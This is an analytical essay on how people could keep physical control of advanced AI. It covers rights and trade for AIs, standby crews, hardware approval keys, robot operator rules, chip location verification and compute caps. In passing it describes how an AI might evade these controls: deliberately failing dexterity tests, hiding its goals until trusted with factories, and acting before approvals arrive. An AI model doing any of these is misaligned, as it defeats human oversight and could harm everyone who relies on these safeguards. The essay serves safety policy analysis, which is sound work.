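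Their proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side cheated on such a small deal, a court could provide a remedy. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. At present, an AI that already expects to be deleted has little to fear from a further penalty.

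Unlike the earlier model of two rival states, this one leaves out the discounting of later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace paid off. That isn't right if the discount is steep enough. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before it, all future trades together can never be worth more than

3 / (1 − d)

At d = 0.9995 that is 6,000, and peace is still the better choice. At d = 0.999 it is 3,000, and attacking is better no matter how long trade could have continued. An AI that made thousands of deals a day might well value future deals enough to keep the peace, but one that expected its developer to replace it within months would value them much less.

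Even in the version of the game that Salib and Goldstein favour, each side should attack if it expects the other to. They think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They concede that the argument fails for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people with similar abilities. Trade also has a mixed record of preventing war between great powers. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

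Rights would also weaken physical control directly, because an AI that can own property can own servers, power stations and eventually robots. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, so that an AI would lose its contracts and property if it used them to increase its ability to harm people. They would also deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. Someone would have to enforce these rules against an AI that had money and, by then, human business partners who wanted it to stay rich. Renting computing time to an AI by the month seems much safer than selling it a data centre, because people can stop renting to it.

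### Would a powerful AI still want to trade?

Deals keep the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Grace (2023) thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication, and broadly rejects the common argument that ants have nothing to offer and that people could simply take it if they did. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, but nobody can explain the job to them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle.

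Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes giving orders easier. Farmers made oxen work for centuries without paying them. Whether a powerful AI would hire people or force them to work depends on which takes fewer resources and whether people can resist.

Salib and Goldstein offer a different reason for AIs to keep trading with people, based on comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers if that freed scarce chips for work it valued more.

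This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the AI were short of energy instead, it would have a strong incentive to take all of it and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose that repairing a server by robot uses chip time worth $50, while a person needs $30 of food, energy and housing for the time the job takes. The AI can pay $40 and both gain. If AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until the person needs $60, the AI will still pay no more than $50, which is too little for the worker to live on.

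Something like this happened to horses. They could still do some jobs after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People are in a better position than horses because they own the farms, mines and power stations, and could live on the rent as long as the AI kept paying it.

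## What could make physical control last longer?

People could live on rent from AI only as long as they could refuse to supply what they owned. Several proposals would help preserve that ability by protecting different layers of physical control, and some are much easier to police than others.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Could inspectors detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation, with trained staff in reserve | Grids, factories and other machines AI can move | Yes, with a surprise drill |
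| Required delays and physical approval | The same machines | They could see a missing lock, but not a careless approval |
| On-site human operators for robots | Robots | Rarely, because a wireless link is easy to hide |
| Ban on robots with human-level dexterity | AI's need for human workers | Fairly easily in hardware, less so in software |
| Chip tracking and concentrated chip production | The machines AI runs on, and the industry behind them | Yes for chip plants, less reliably for chips |
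| Counts of the workers AI needs | Nothing directly, but they give warning | Only with access to firms' records |

### Staff who can run the plant

Governments already give advice of this kind. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from security agencies in the United States and six other countries on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance calls for fail-safes, a manual override and a person in the loop for critical decisions, according to SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*. It also warns that staff may lose their skills if they rely too much on AI, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*.

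One remedy is the standby crew, which cost each chemical plant $5m a year in the earlier example. Ten owners could share one crew and pay $500,000 each, which would work well if one plant's AI failed. But if all ten used the same AI and it turned against its owners, nine plants would have no crew.

A regulator could test the rule by arriving unannounced and asking the crew to run the plant for a week with the AI switched off. A drill on a date the owner picked would prove much less. The test would also catch an owner who kept the crew but installed equipment that nobody could adjust by hand.

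The crew's skills would still fade without practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors in its data. Pilots at least fly every week, whereas a standby crew might wait twenty years for an emergency. By then, both the owner and the regulator may see the crew as a waste of money.

### Keys and waiting times

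Luuk recommends that critical actions require human approval through hardware, such as a physical key, which an AI can't turn by sending a message. He wants several people to share the authority, so that an AI couldn't gain control by persuading just one of them. He also recommends compulsory delays for critical digital actions and keeping AI models in an "advisory" mode by default.

The staff time needed for approvals depends on how many actions count as critical. Suppose a port's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and 50 of them need approval. If two people each spend five minutes per approval, that takes a little over eight hours of staff time a day. If 5,000 decisions need approval, it takes about 100 full-time staff. The list of critical actions therefore has to be short, but a short list makes it easier for an AI to do something dangerous through a series of small steps that nobody has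 to approve.

Inspectors can easily check that a machine has a lock, but not that the people with the keys think before using them. An owner could test the staff by slipping in requests they should refuse. If two people each miss one bad request in ten and judge independently, both miss only one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same ones, in which case the second person adds almost nothing.

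Luuk's simulation suggests why commercial pressure might gradually weaken these approvals. In the digital setting, the delays added about 41 units of time to the superintelligent agent's work and 56 to the regular agent's, so they would annoy ordinary users too. Luuk accepts that approvals can't stop an AI that gets around them and acts before anyone responds. This is most likely where there is no physical barrier, as with automatic financial transfers or changes to cloud computers.

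### Rules for robots

A reader of Understanding AI suggested that repair robots should take orders only from an operator on site, who could run up to ten of them. Only officers could control police and military robots.

The reader thought this would still be economical, and a rough calculation supports that. A $30-an-hour operator shared among ten robots adds $3 an hour to the cost of each. Binder's $30,000 robot, replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour, would then pay for itself after about 1,100 hours instead of 1,000. Thirty million robots working around the clock would need 3 million operators on duty at any moment, or about 13 million people on 40-hour weeks. That many people could cause a lot of trouble for an AI by refusing to work.

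But a firm that secretly gave each operator 100 robots would save another $2.70 an hour per robot. For a robot that ran nonstop, that is about $24,000 a year, nearly its purchase price. The rule could also fail even if everyone obeyed it, because an operator who passes on whatever the software recommends is on site but decides very little, like the warehouse staff who pack the items listed on a screen.

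A ban on dexterous robots should be easier to police, as the reader who proposed it argued, because inspectors can see a robot's hand. If the ban held worldwide, it would probably protect people for longer than any other measure here, since AI would still need tens of millions of workers. It might also win support from people who care little about AI takeover, because it is also meant to protect jobs.

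A legal limit on robot dexterity would be hard to enforce because dexterity depends on software as well as hands. If Cotra is right that software is the main limit on robots, an update could make a clumsy, legal robot dexterous overnight without changing anything an inspector could see. Inspectors could instead test whether robots can do tasks such as wiring a socket, but an AI could deliberately fail the test to keep its robots legal.

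The reader expected some countries to build dexterous robots for their armies despite the ban, and thought that strong, clumsy robots could destroy them. That might work on a battlefield, but a country whose factories no longer needed workers would still have an economic advantage, and the ban's huge cost would make that advantage larger.

### Knowing where the chips are

Barnett wants governments to find existing stockpiles of AI chips and require that new chips run only after their location is verified. He would also limit direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing power from cloud companies instead. Most chips would then stay in a few large buildings, but customers would lose some privacy and independence.

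Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there couldn't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. To fool the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer near the server.

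The smuggler could also disconnect the chip and never answer. What happens then depends on the law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them. Either way, the authorities would learn that a chip was missing, but it would keep working instead of stopping as it would under Barnett's proposal.

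A single missing shipment could hold enough chips to train a frontier model. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says smugglers have moved as many as 10,000 GPUs at once, which is Barnett's lower figure for training one. The American bureau that enforces the export rules also has very few resources, so it might not follow up every alarm.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold because they come from only a few plants. Barnett therefore wants to keep production concentrated and to limit chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept future inspections. Another American bill, the Match Act, would make US allies stop selling this equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that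 congressional leaders had agreed to attach both bills to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The Match Act would be costly for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, because China accounts for about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

These bills are meant to hold back China, which isn't the same as keeping AI under control. They may slow the spread of chips for some years, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own complete chip industry. Being cut off by the United States may also make China less willing to admit American inspectors. Barnett recommends that the two countries start by telling each other where their main data centres are and how capable their AI has become.

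Even a chip that is where it is supposed to be could be used to train a forbidden model. Barnett wants governments to pay for monitoring devices that can tell training from inference and can withstand an attack by a state. So far, only prototypes and demonstrations exist.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Regularly counting the workers that AI production needs would cost little compared with banning robots, and would show how quickly events were settling Cotra and Lee's disagreement. Barnett proposes that governments collect related information from AI companies, including their systems' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. He also suggests protecting whistleblowers and perhaps stationing inspectors at the companies permanently, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

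Cotra thinks it would probably be more useful for companies to publish figures on staffing and automation than to report them confidentially to a government body. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, she says the right indicators are still changing and need open scientific discussion, and that a small agency might not understand the evidence or raise the alarm in time. She compares confidential reporting to fighting COVID-19 with data that only governments could see. Companies would presumably object that publishing detailed figures would help their competitors.

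The figures would also be out of date. If the number of workers needed halves every year and the count is published a year late, it will be twice the true number. A sudden advance in robotics could make the error much larger.

Counting how many people AI needs won't restrain anyone unless people have agreed what to do about the result. A government could decide now that the rule on robot operators will take effect once the number falls below 10 million. If Lee is right, this would impose little burden, because the rule might not apply for decades. But firms close to the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the count.

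### Would alignment be cheaper?

The reader who expected physical control to cost more than alignment compared Lee's position to not fearing the monster under the bed but wanting to "burn the bed just in case". People could let an AI run robots and factories if it were aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals they intended.

This is a good objection to banning dexterous robots, but a poor one to standby crews that raise the price of chemicals by less than 3 per cent, or to keys for 50 decisions a day. The comparison also sets a known cost against an unknown one, since nobody can say how much research alignment will take.

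Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether alignment had succeeded, because an AI with hidden goals would have good reason to behave well until people gave it control of the factories. An owner who wrongly believes that an AI is aligned may dismiss the people who could have taken over from it. Physical safeguards limit the damage from that mistake, so they are most useful while researchers are still unsure whether the AI is aligned.

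Alignment would protect people in some cases where physical control can't. Luuk says alignment would be the only protection left if a superintelligence could always get past people's controls. But alignment wouldn't stop firms or states from handing over physical control. A perfectly obedient AI could still replace a plant's operators, and a general could still use one to win a war.

### Not building AGI

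Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not build AGI at all, at least until they can do so safely. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, defines it as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack one of these, and calls controllable AI of this kind "Tool AI", much as Tegmark does. His plan has four main parts:

1. Developers measure and report the computation that their larger models use.
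2. Governments cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations a second. They can adjust both limits later.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties are liable for harm even if nobody can prove fault. In some cases their executives are criminally liable.
4. Regulators license the more capable systems, and require numerical guarantees of safety before anyone develops the most capable.

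Criminal liability might deter executives whose company could never pay for a catastrophe.

To enforce the caps, Aguirre would have each chip do a limited amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence. The authorities could then turn a model off by not renewing the licence, which could require signatures from several governments. He says current chips contain the hardware for a first version of this system. It would help with stolen models, since a copied file would need licensed chips to run. It would not restrict chips that lacked the mechanism or whose owners had disabled it.

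The caps are fairly loose. Aguirre roughly estimates that reaching the cap of 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100 chips. If one human-level AI worker needs 10^14 operations a second, as Karnofsky supposed, a system could run a million of them within the cap. Aguirre concedes that caps probably won't prevent dangerous AGI unless they are quite low. He intends them mainly to prevent superintelligence and relies on liability and regulation for AGI.

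Compute limits would also weaken with time. If training gets three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^28 operations today would fit under the cap in about two years. Aguirre expects the limits to become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, and says his plan would buy "valuable time".

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same Keep The Future Human essay, claims that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. It admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that if people wait, almost everyone will still get the benefits later. This understates the harm of waiting, because about 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived if AGI had produced better medicine sooner. A long delay could still be right if the danger is as great as Aguirre believes.

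Luuk is sceptical about limiting intelligence. If an AI is improving itself very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, so containment must already be in place. If it is improving slowly, limits on what it can operate will also have time to work. A deliberately weakened AI is also less useful, and somebody else may build a stronger one. Aguirre proposes an agreement that includes at least the United States and China, with caps in place before anyone builds superintelligence. That would solve the timing problem, but it depends on the sort of treaty that rival states have found hard to keep.

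Aguirre's proposal also depends on physical control, because governments couldn't enforce its caps without authority over chips and the plants that make them. It would use that control early, while the important machines are few and easy to find.

### Control as a way to gain time

None of these measures has to last for ever if it holds until researchers or governments find a lasting solution, such as reliable alignment or a treaty that countries can enforce. Suppose physical control fails at a yearly rate h and a lasting solution arrives at a yearly rate r. If both rates stay constant, the chance that neither has happened after t years is

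e^(−(r + h)t)

Whenever one of them does happen, the chance that it is the solution equals its share of the combined rate. So the chance that the solution comes first is

r / (r + h)

With r at 5 per cent:

| Yearly rate at which control fails (h) | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 83% |

The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. Cutting h from 10 to 5 per cent raises the chance from one third to one half. Doubling r to 10 per cent while keeping h at 10 per cent has the same effect, so safeguards and alignment research are partly substitutes. But if nobody works on a lasting solution, r is zero, and better safeguards only postpone the failure.

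Control probably won't fail at a constant rate, because AI will become more capable and people more dependent on it. Suppose h is 2 per cent for ten years and 20 per cent after that, with r still at 5 per cent. The solution then comes before control fails about 46 per cent of the time. If standby crews, chip tracking and the other measures extend the safer period to twenty years, the figure rises to about 59 per cent.

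However, safeguards may encourage people to take more risks. A government that has chip tracking and standby crews may let companies build more powerful AI sooner. If the measures cut h from 10 to 5 per cent and faster development raised it back to 10, they would have cost money without lowering h. If h rose above 10 per cent, people would be worse off than without the measures.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found that seat belts save lives overall, so riskier behavior needn't cancel the benefit. But drivers see crashes often enough to know that a seat belt doesn't make them invulnerable, while an AI company may never see its safeguards tested by a hostile system.

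Faster development could also bring a solution sooner, for example if better AI helps with alignment research. If faster development raised both r and h by 50%, the chance of the solution coming first wouldn't change. The objection is serious if development speeds up the danger more than the solution, which seems likely when companies compete mainly on capability. Regulators could reduce the false confidence by publishing the results of every surprise drill, including those where the crew couldn't keep the plant running.
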